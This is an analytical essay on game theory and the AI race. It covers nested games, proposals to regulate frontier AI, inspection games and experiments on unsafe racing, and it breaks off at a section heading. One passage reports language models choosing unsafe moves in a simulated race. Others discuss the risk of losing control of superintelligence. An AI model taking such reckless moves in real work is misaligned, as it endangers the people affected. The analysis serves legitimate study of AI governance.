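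Then on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities stop a company from training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The law would also impose what he calls a speed limit. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation.

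| Proposal | What a leading developer gives up | What it could gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Secrecy, money and some freedom to manage | Proof that it keeps its promises | Efficient if rivals match it |
| Joint limits with an antitrust waiver | The chance to pull further ahead | The same limits on rivals, and perhaps less competition | Efficient among the leaders, possibly consolidating against others |
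| OpenAI's mandatory national rules | Freedom to release models when it likes | Rules that also bind companies unwilling to cooperate | Depends on the text |
| White House accord | Very little, since it is voluntary | Public credit, and an argument that no law is needed | Consolidating if it takes the place of a law |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Some of the speed it gets from its newest model | Time to study the model while rivals wait too | Efficient or new deal, depending on who has to wait |

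The accord changes the least, because breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine, so racing is still the best response in the prisoner's dilemma above. It could do more in an assurance game, where outside auditors might show each developer that the others were holding back. Amodei credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his own across the industry, but two months later he asked for a law.

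Evaluators matter for the same reason. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that nobody outside a data centre could tell whether it was training the next model or answering users' questions. A limit on self-improvement is therefore unenforceable without someone inside. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable, so letting them in, Anthropic's one unilateral concession, also makes it practical to impose the later limits on everybody.

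### A barrier to rivals?

Critics saw the September plan as an attempt to fix the market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that only rich, established companies could afford the rules, and that the rules would hold back the makers of open models, which anyone can download. The economist George Stigler made a general version of this argument in 1971, writing that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Trump asked, in effect, when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

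In answer to Trump, Amodei hasn't claimed to be seeking any such thing. He says coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage. Critics find this suspicious, but anyone in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same about a law that binds both sides, since an efficient rule doesn't require self-sacrifice from the people who ask for it.

The cost argument is strongest for small companies. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million, and it would ruin one earning $10 million. Lawfare reports that bills have dealt with this by covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this spares them. The burden could still reach them if large customers demanded the same paperwork from every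 supplier. A developer that wanted a barrier against startups would oppose the threshold or try to lower it. But the threshold does not protect a company that is big enough to be covered and still far behind the leaders.

The design of the waiting period would show more. Suppose Anthropic reaches a capability level four months before a rival, and the wait is three months. If every developer must wait after reaching that level, Anthropic can start using its new model in month three and the rival in month seven, so the lead stays at four months. If only models that set a new record have to wait, Anthropic starts in month three and the rival in month four, so the lead shrinks to one month. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait applies to models that raise the highest level of performance, which is closer to the second version, the one that hurts the leader. But 14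 days is short, and the trial doesn't require anything of rivals.

Amodei also turned down two things an established company might be expected to want. thezvi quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that a federal law should be a floor which states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes carelessly. Big companies usually prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, and a legal shield would be most valuable to those with the most customers. If Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same terms as its chief executive, that would be good evidence against the barrier reading.

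Concessions that cost a developer money are better evidence of its commitment than endorsements. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls the evaluators a credible signal because they bind Anthropic, whereas the joint limits bind its competitors. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the evaluators have constrained developers less than promised. The blogger thezvi finds that developers have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept another as its real policy. If developers can satisfy a rule on paper, they give up little by supporting it.

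A company's record from when it was weaker is harder to fake. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the US Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI and could not have been confident of leading the industry. By the reasoning about uncertainty above, a developer in that position should favour even-handed rules. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic still wanted a record-based waiting period as the leader and a level-based one after falling behind, since each would then favour its rival.

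A developer could also want a barrier out of sincere concern about safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to improve safety across the industry by example, and that this works better if it is the leading company, although being ahead also accelerates the field. A developer that believes this has a safety reason to prefer rules that keep it ahead. Its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a company protecting its profits, and the effect on its smaller rivals would be the same. So we can't infer people's motives from the type of institution they propose, and a consolidating rule isn't efficient just because its proposers meant well.

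### When the alternative is a stricter law

Until November, the likely alternative to new AI rules was no rules. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have joined calls for a bill. Some want much stricter rules than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

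A developer may support a moderate law to avoid a ban. Suppose it values having no law at 4, a moderate law at 3 and a ban at 0. If it is sure that Congress would otherwise do nothing, it should oppose the moderate law. If blocking that law would lead to a ban with a probability above one in four, the developer should support it. An observer who assumed that the only alternative was no law would think the company was inviting a burden on itself, when it was trying to avoid a heavier one.

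This could explain why Amodei published a detailed outline four weeks after the midterm elections. It explains his September essay less well, since he wrote it before anyone knew the result, and it doesn't explain his Senate testimony at all. It might fit some of his rivals better. Common Dreams notes that his proposal has more detail and more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a company that only wanted to head off a ban would have little reason to specify limits before it had to. Once Congress has a draft, the amendments each developer seeks in private will be better evidence than the essays. A federal ceiling on state laws, a defence against lawsuits and a waiting period triggered at a fixed level of capability would all favour the companies already ahead.

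## When a nested-games explanation is empty, and how to test it

Amodei's proposals fit several motives, and an observer who looked hard enough could find an arena to match each of them. Tsebelis writes that, within a rational-choice approach and assuming adequate information, nested games are "the only explanation" for seemingly suboptimal choices. If he were right, an observer could assume that another game existed and would only have to find it.

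### The "only explanation" argument

An observer can misjudge what an actor wants in the principal arena itself, so Tsebelis is too quick to attribute every misjudged payoff to another arena once he has set aside irrationality and error. If the Finnish Socialists of 1956 disliked Paasikivi more than Kekkonen, keeping Fagerholm in was their best move in the presidential contest alone, and the explanation need not involve their activists. Calling every unexpected preference an arena would make Tsebelis's claim true by definition, and it would then explain nothing.

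Tsebelis's assumption of rationality is also demanding, because it requires actors' beliefs to obey the laws of probability. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critique of game theory in the study of war and peace, cites abundant experimental evidence that people don't revise their beliefs as those laws require. Suppose one AI model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw, and a safety test flags 90% of flawed models but also 9% of sound ones. A flagged model then has only about a 9% chance of being flawed. A manager who thinks the chance is 90% will overreact, and one who has seen ten false alarms may ignore the result. Either could make a poor choice even if no other arena affected their payoffs.

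Tsebelis (1989) partly answers this in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, arguing that people who simply switch to whatever has been working better can end up behaving like perfectly rational players. But that takes many rounds, so the argument doesn't help with a choice made only once.

Tsebelis also relies on actors correcting their mistakes, but they can only correct the mistakes they notice. If each reckless release of a model has a 5% chance of causing an accident, a developer has about a 60% chance of getting through ten of them without one. A developer that did so would probably conclude that it had been right all along. Even if mistakes are infrequent overall, which is all Tsebelis claims, they can be common among puzzling choices, because observers pick out choices that look wrong. If 2% of an actor's choices are mistakes, and another 4% are good moves that look wrong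 because of a second arena, then one puzzling choice in three is a mistake.

Neither states nor AI developers have adequate information, because they don't know how dangerous the next model will be or what their rivals are doing. Game theorists can model uncertainty, as with the Labour MPs who did not know whether their activists were diehards. An observer then has to judge a choice by what the actor believed at the time, and doesn't need a second game to explain a sensible bet that went badly.

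### An arena for every move

A more serious objection is that an observer can always find another arena, so a nested-games explanation can fit any move. The earlier leader loses 2 points against her rival by racing and gains 5 at home, so by the switching condition she races if her weight on domestic politics is above 0.4. If the observer infers that weight from her move, he will conclude that it is above 0.4 if she races and below 0.4 if she holds back, so neither move could count against the explanation. If he can also choose the size of the domestic gain, or add arenas such as her donors and her place in history, he can explain any choice by anyone.

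Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made a similar complaint about rational choice in general in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They argued that its theories had become very elaborate but still had few successful applications to real politics. They partly blamed post hoc theorising, in which a scholar starts from a known fact and works out what a rational actor would have had to want to produce it. According to Hindmoor (2010), in *'Major Combat Operations Have Ended'?*, attitudes to rational choice fundamentally divided political science in the 1990s.

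In security studies, Walt looked at the articles containing a formal mathematical model that four leading journals published between 1989 and 1998, and found that roughly 60% had no systematic evidence. He also criticized some of the models that scholars had tested. In *War and Reason*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman argue that a democracy facing a non-democracy may strike first because it fears that the other side will exploit its reluctance to fight. They illustrate this with Turkey, then a democracy, which did not use force against Greece over Cyprus in 1967 but did in 1974. Walt points out that the Greek army had seized power at the start of the 1967 crisis, so Turkey was facing a dictatorship both times. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman say that the dictatorship's domestic constraints were "more typical of a democracy". Walt concludes that they were tailoring the record to fit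 the theory.

Another book he examines, *The Balance of Power* by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, predicts European alliances between 1870 and 1914 from the resources each alliance would bring its members. The book rules out a Franco-German alliance because of the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, and uses German mistrust of Russia to explain why Germany chose a less profitable alliance with Austria. Both considerations were real, but they weren't part of the model, and the book brought them in where the model's predictions failed. An observer does the same thing by adding an arena only when the principal one predicts the wrong choice.

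Defenders of rational choice replied that Green and Shapiro had compared it with an ideal of science instead of a concrete alternative. Walt is open to the same reply, since he says that he does not compare formal theory with other methods. Another response to Green and Shapiro was that demanding accurate predictions could encourage instrumentalism, the view that a theory's assumptions need not be true if its predictions are, and that scholars should instead ask whether the theory applies to a particular case. Walt accepts that formal models expose hidden assumptions and catch errors of logic. Hovi wanted Tsebelis to be more precise in this way, but a precise explanation still needs evidence.

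These replies imply that a nested-games explanation should do better than a named rival and should describe what happened in the case. Tsebelis's study of French elections meets the first requirement, because the ideological theory he was arguing against made different predictions. His Labour and Belgian cases are closer to what Green and Shapiro objected to, because he began with known conflicts and showed how rational people could have produced them.

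### Rivals to a nested-games explanation

Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing its safety tests, has an accident and loses customers. A nested-games explanation might be that the early release impressed investors who were about to decide on the developer's funding. The release could also be explained without a second arena.

| Explanation | What happened | What would support it |
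|---|---|---|
| Error or misperception | Managers wrongly thought that a rival was about to launch | They wait next time, once they know better, though the investors have not changed |
| Different beliefs about risk | Managers put the chance of an accident at 5%, and critics put it at 15% | They wait when new evidence raises their estimate |
| Different values | Managers think that getting the model to users early is worth an accident | They release early even when investors don't care |
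| Habit | The company always launches in spring | It launches in spring even if investors decide in autumn |
| No coherent goal | Several departments each took a decision, and nobody put them together | The result depends on who handles the release, or in what order |

Different beliefs are easy to mistake for different payoffs. If an early release is worth 2 points and an accident costs 20, releasing early is the better choice if the chance of an accident is below 10%. Managers who put it at 5% and critics who put it at 15% will disagree about whether to release early even if they agree on the payoffs and options. An observer who assumed that the managers shared the critics' estimate would look for a hidden gain of at least 1 point to explain the release.

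An organisation may have no coherent goal even if everyone in it is rational. Suppose three executives decide by majority vote whether to launch a model, test it further or shelve it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of sales | Launch | Test | Shelve |
| Head of safety | Test | Shelve | Launch |
| Head of finance | Shelve | Launch | Test |

A majority of the three executives prefers launching the model to testing it, a majority prefers testing to shelving, and a majority prefers shelving to launching. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the company's choice depends on the order of the votes. No set of payoffs for "the company" can reproduce this, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Each executive may well be answering to people in another arena, but that would be a nested-games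 explanation of three individuals' choices rather than the company's.

### Four tests

An observer can avoid inventing an explanation after the fact by naming the arenas and payoffs beforehand. For a past event, he has to settle them without using the choice he wants to explain, but other decisions can help. If the leader in the example once gave up 3 points in a trade dispute to gain 5 at home, her weight on domestic politics is at least 0.6, and we should expect her to race. If she once refused to give up even 1 point for the same gain, her weight is at most 0.2, and we should expect her to hold back. As long as her weight is fairly stable, her next choice can prove the explanation wrong.

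The direction of a payoff needs checking as well as its size. James Fearon's model of international crises, for example, assumes that leaders suffer politically at home when they back down. Walt objects that the British and French governments did not suffer in this way when they gave way over the Rhineland in 1936 and at Munich in 1938, because their publics didn't want a war. An observer who assumed that voters always punish retreat would have misjudged the domestic arena in both countries.

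If the explanation is right, the actor's move should also change when the other arena changes enough. At a weight of 0.6, the leader should stop racing once her domestic gain falls below about 3.3. A fall from 5 to 4 should make no difference, so an observer who has not estimated the payoffs cannot tell whether her failure to respond counts against the explanation. The most informative changes are those she didn't cause, such as a court's decision to postpone an election. Leaders can stir up their own followers, as in Belgium, so a rise in public enthusiasm for racing may result from her decision to race.

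Another test is to compare actors who differ only in the other arena. This is hard because actors partly choose their arenas. A developer that is eager to race will look for investors who like speed, so impatient investors and early releases may go together even if the investors have no influence. The Cyprus comparison failed because Greece was a dictatorship in both crises, so the difference between democracy and dictatorship could not explain why Turkey behaved differently. Tsebelis did better in France by comparing the same parties across constituencies with different local balances of forces.

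Finally, an explanation can be tested against any records of the actor's reasoning. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman say that France backed down in the Fashoda crisis with Britain in 1898 because it preferred giving way to fighting. According to Walt, their only independent evidence of French preferences is the foreign minister's remark that war was better than national dishonour, which would imply the opposite. The minister was probably bluffing, but only private papers could show that. Walt would also like evidence that the leaders reasoned roughly as the model assumes. Cabinet minutes that recorded hours of discussion about the rival and no mention of voters would count against a domestic explanation, though politicians may leave such motives out of the minutes.

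Not all rational-choice theorists accept this last test. Walt notes that they disagree about whether a theory must match how people actually decide or only the outcome. Matching the outcome isn't enough to test a nested-games explanation, because all the rival explanations in the earlier table predict the same early release.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Watching for a change in the actor's behaviour can mislead if an opponent is adjusting at the same time. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating a rational opponent as a fixed part of the environment, like the weather, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after Crusoe, who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. For example, a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, because the police respond to how many people speed.

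Suppose a regulator decides whether to inspect an AI developer, and the developer decides whether to break a safety rule. Each cell lists the regulator's payoff first, then the developer's. *F* is the fine.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | −1, 0 | 1, −*F* |
| Regulator does not inspect | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |

No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. Inspecting is then wasteful, so the regulator stops, the developer starts violating, and the regulator goes back to inspecting. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

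Let *p* be the probability of a violation. Inspecting gives the regulator *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and not inspecting gives it −2*p*. These are equal when *p* is ¼. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection. Violating gives the developer 2(1 − *q*) − *qF*, and complying gives it 0. These are equal when *q* is 2/(2 + *F*).

| Fine | Probability of inspection | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
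| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 18 | 1/10 | 1/4 |

So a bigger fine leads to fewer inspections but doesn't change the probability of a violation. That probability has to make the *regulator* indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on the regulator's payoffs. If the regulator lost 5 instead of 2 by missing a violation, the probability would fall from one in four to one in seven.

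This result could easily mislead someone testing a nested-games explanation. Suppose the developer breaks the rule because its investors reward speed, and they then increase the reward, so that an uncaught violation is worth 4 instead of 2. With a fine of 6, the probability of an inspection rises from 25% to 40%, and the probability of a violation stays at 25%. An observer who watched only the developer would conclude that the investors had no influence, although it violates the rule only because of their rewards. It also matters when the observer looks. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may reduce violations at first, until the police notice and relax enforcement.

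This seems to contradict *Nested Games*, in which changing an actor's payoffs changes that actor's own behaviour, but the two results apply to different games. In the earlier assurance game, a domestic gain above 1 made racing the best response to either move, so the rival could not cancel the effect. In the inspection game, each player's best move depends on the other's, and at every combination of moves, one of them would do better by switching.

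Tsebelis thinks the result holds for regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers supervising their staff. He cites as indirect evidence a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that punishment deters crime. That is weak support, because badly measured data would also have shown no effect.

### Are one-shot, two-person games enough?

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook attack the argument in "Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?" (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange with Tsebelis. Bianco thinks the game should be repeated. The example above supports this if the regulator publishes its inspection rate every year. With a fine of 6, developers will comply as long as the regulator inspects just over a quarter of the time. The regulator then loses about 0.25 a year on inspections that find nothing, compared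 with 0.5 a year in the one-shot equilibrium. It could avoid that loss for a year by not inspecting, but if developers then stopped trusting it, it would go back to losing 0.5 every year. A regulator with a discount factor of at least about 0.5 therefore keeps inspecting, and violations almost disappear.

With a fine of 2, the regulator would have to inspect half the time to get the same result. That would cost it 0.5 a year, no better than the one-shot equilibrium, so it has no reason to do it. A heavier fine can therefore reduce violations after all when the game is repeated, because the regulator needs fewer inspections to keep up its reputation, which can make the reputation worth keeping. A law that fixed the inspection rate would have the same effect.

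The exchange's subtitle also raises the question of whether two players are enough. Ordeshook had reason to press that point, because "the public" is many people with different payoffs. Tsebelis had argued that its members need not act as one, since the equilibrium is the same if each chooses the action with the higher payoff. But differences between members matter for nested games. Suppose there are 100 developers, each with a different gain from breaking the rule. The inspection rate settles at the level where the 25 with the most to gain violate and the other 75 comply. If the investors behind one of the 75 start to reward speed, that developer may begin to violate, and the regulator then inspects slightly more often until another violator starts to comply. The total stays at 25, but outside arenas explain which developers violate. We could therefore detect the investors' influence by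 comparing developers, but not by watching the total.

### Racing in the laboratory

Researchers can leave out the other arenas in an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. The unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

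The unsafe move risked a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned. The risk grew with the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and it applied only to players who won or tied. No voters, investors or employees were watching, so if two players raced recklessly, the reason had to be in the game or in the players themselves.

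Some unsafe play is an ordinary best response. Against a rival who plays safe for all nine rounds, a player who also plays safe earns 59 points, including half the prize. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. Even in the riskiest group, the chance of losing them is 10%, so the average is about 99. But if both players play unsafe throughout, each averages 27 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and only 7 when it is 90%. We would therefore expect much more caution in the riskiest group.

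Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted this before collecting their data, but they were wrong. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe move about equally often. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they would play either. An observer who saw a real company show such indifference to risk might well have looked to its investors for an explanation.

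The researchers then explored the data for other patterns and found that players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later, perhaps out of habit or temperament.

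The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both played safe, players were less likely to turn unsafe the further ahead they were. This pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It disappeared for players who had just made an unsafe move. The researchers warn that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't show that one player's move caused the next.

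Some players may have brought another arena with them, such as their pride or a wish to please the researchers. But calling pride an arena only renames the unexplained part of their behavior unless we can say how proud players should play differently from others.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI language models with the human players in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe move 56% of the time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano made it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Google Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The models all had the same rules and payoffs, and none had an outside arena.

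Misunderstanding may account for part of this. When Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't give this test to the models in the main comparison, which may have understood the game better. Changing one line in the instructions, from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most daring, raised the share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

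Players in identical circumstances differed by as much as 66 percentage points in these results, so if a company with impatient investors is more reckless than one with patient investors, the investors may not be the reason. An experiment could isolate the effect of a second arena by adding one for half the pairs of players, chosen at random. This could be an audience that gave each player 3 points for every round spent in the lead, whoever won the prize. If those pairs made many more unsafe moves than the others, the audience would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to compare whole pairs, because within a pair, a player without an audience might copy a reckless rival who had one, which would hide part of the effect.

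## Do domestic arenas explain why states race?

Researchers can't run that experiment on governments, because they can't give half of them a domestic audience and the rest none. Instead, they have to check two premises separately. The first is that restraint would be the better move if the states had only each other to consider. If that is false, racing is the best move in the principal arena, and there is no puzzle to explain. The second is that leaders gain enough at home by racing to outweigh what they lose abroad.

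### Is restraint the better move between states?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task) as a single game between two states that each choose to race or to pause. In this model, one of them eventually develops superintelligence whatever they choose, so pausing makes the technology safer but doesn't prevent it. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, its AI is safe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance that its win ends in catastrophe for both sides.

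A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which ranges from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The lower the technological uncertainty, the more reliably the faster state wins.

Take two equally capable states, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1.

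| Own move | Rival's move | Chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 82% | 12% | 0.695 − 0.123*C* |
| Pause | Race | 18% | 12% | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| Race | Race | 50% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better move only when *C* is above 1.59, meaning a catastrophe is more than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, *C* must be above 8.86. The second threshold is much higher because racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 0 to 12% if the rival pauses, but only from 12% to 15% if the rival races.

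So the loss from a catastrophe determines which game the states are playing. Below 1.59 it is a prisoner's dilemma, between 1.59 and 8.86 it is an assurance game, and above 8.86 each state pauses whatever the other does. However large the loss, both states do better if both pause than if both race, since the payoff from mutual racing is never more than 0.425.

When one state is ahead, it can do best to pause even if the other races. This happens, for example, if its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both make the same move, and *C* is 2. The trailing state does best to race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

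Their 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its algebra is correct, though, and easy to check.

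### Other models of the same race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, reach a similar result with a simpler model. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for people on most mental work. The first to build it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than ½. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

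Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and lowers it by *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is bigger than the loss, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 1.6. A loss of 2 is enough to make mutual restraint stable, but if accelerating also brought a leader 0.5 at home, her total gain would be 2.1 and mutual restraint would no longer be stable.

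In the RAND model, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates, because one reckless country is enough to expose both to the full danger. Roussel and colleagues instead make the danger depend on who wins, so a state that is frightened enough can choose to pause even if its rival doesn't.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries also collect returns every year until AGI arrives, much as domestic rewards from voters and investors come every year. In the example with a cost of 2, accelerating alone loses a country 0.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the country collects returns for nine years on average before it does, so an extra 0.05 a year from accelerating outweighs the loss. If the chance is 50%, it collects returns for only one year on average, and the extra return has to be more than 0.4. A small domestic reward can therefore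 break a truce most easily when people think AGI is far away.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that, if so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. An AI able to beat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow democracy at home. A state that believed all this would much prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

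They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their text implies payoffs of 10 for restraining together, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraining alone. The printed table swaps the two one-sided payoffs, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. A domestic gain of 1 from racing raises that threshold to two in nine, and only a gain above 8 would make mutual restraint unstable.

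They assume this ranking based on the dangers they describe, whereas the other two models show how bad a catastrophe must be to produce it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, similarly finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The first premise therefore holds only for a government that takes catastrophe seriously.

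### What a gain at home would change

Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the things their model leaves out. They note that a governing party in the United States also competes to keep the presidency every four years, so it may choose short-term policies that go against the country's long-term interest.

We can extend their model by supposing that racing also gives each leader a gain at home worth 0.1, a tenth of the value of a safe win, whatever the rival does. This extension is ours but uses their payoffs.

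| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Game without the gain | Game with a gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
| 0.17 to 1.59 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.59 to 2.40 | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.40 to 8.86 | Assurance | Assurance |
| 8.86 to 12.52 | Pausing always best | Assurance |
| Above 12.52 | Pausing always best | Pausing always best |

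With the domestic gain, the thresholds for *C* rise from 1.59 and 8.86 to 2.40 and 12.52. The gain alone destroys a stable truce only in the narrow range where *C* is between 1.59 and 2.40. Above that range, the gain raises how confident a leader must be that the rival will pause. If *C* is 4, a leader with no domestic gain should pause if she thinks the rival is at least 31% likely to pause. With the gain, she has to think it at least 54% likely.

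Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good would need a domestic gain of more than 1 to race against a rival who had paused. That is more than the whole value of winning the race. Hardly any election is worth that much to a country, though one may be to a leader. A president who will be out of office when superintelligence arrives may give less weight to both the win and the catastrophe, while she gets the full gain at home now. If she gives the race's outcomes half their full weight, a gain of 0.1 has the effect of 0.2, and the first threshold rises to 3.22.

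### Racing without a gain at home

The model can also express two other explanations. One is that leaders sincerely think they must win the race. *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival. A leader who thinks the two are equally bad has a *C* of zero and races regardless of domestic politics.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as no better than a catastrophe. Building it is then the safer choice. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would make holding back safer, so a leader who reasons this way should strongly want inspections.

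The other explanation is misjudged risk. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, but a leader believes the chance is 5%. If she is right about how much faster racing is, she will join a mutual pause only if *C* is above 6.77.

| The leader | Pauses with a rival who pauses if *C* is above |
|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 15%, no domestic gain | 1.59 |
| Believes the risk is 15%, domestic gain of 0.1 | 2.40 |
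| The same, but counts the race at half its value | 3.22 |
| Believes the risk is 5%, no domestic gain | 6.77 |

A domestic gain would have to be about 0.64 to have the same effect as that mistake. Disagreement about the risk is therefore a strong rival to the nested-games explanation, particularly since nobody knows how large the risk is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

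### Do voters reward racing?

The simplest domestic arena is an election, but polls suggest that voters aren't pushing states to race. According to a Future of Life Institute poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute favors that position, but polls by others also found widespread worry about AI. Reuters/Ipsos found in 2023 that 61% of Americans thought AI put humanity's future at risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day "destroy humanity".

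These polls show people's opinions, not which issues decide their votes. If the other 36% all want to race, and are more than about 1.8 times as likely as the 64% to change their vote over the issue, racing still wins votes overall. That is possible if the 36% include people whose jobs and savings depend on AI, but no poll cited here measures how likely either group is to change its vote. People may also want both to beat China and to hold superintelligence back, and the answer a politician gets will depend on which question she asks.

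Elections can matter even when they don't reward racing, because they can disrupt long-term strategy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI, in which participants acted as governments and technology companies. In these games, American elections repeatedly disrupted long-term strategy, especially when the presidency moved to the right, while players representing China were generally more consistent about reducing risk. The evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the players were only acting. The three noted that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Still, the finding fits the earlier point that a leader who may lose office cares less about keeping a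 truce.

### Industry and the security bureaucracy

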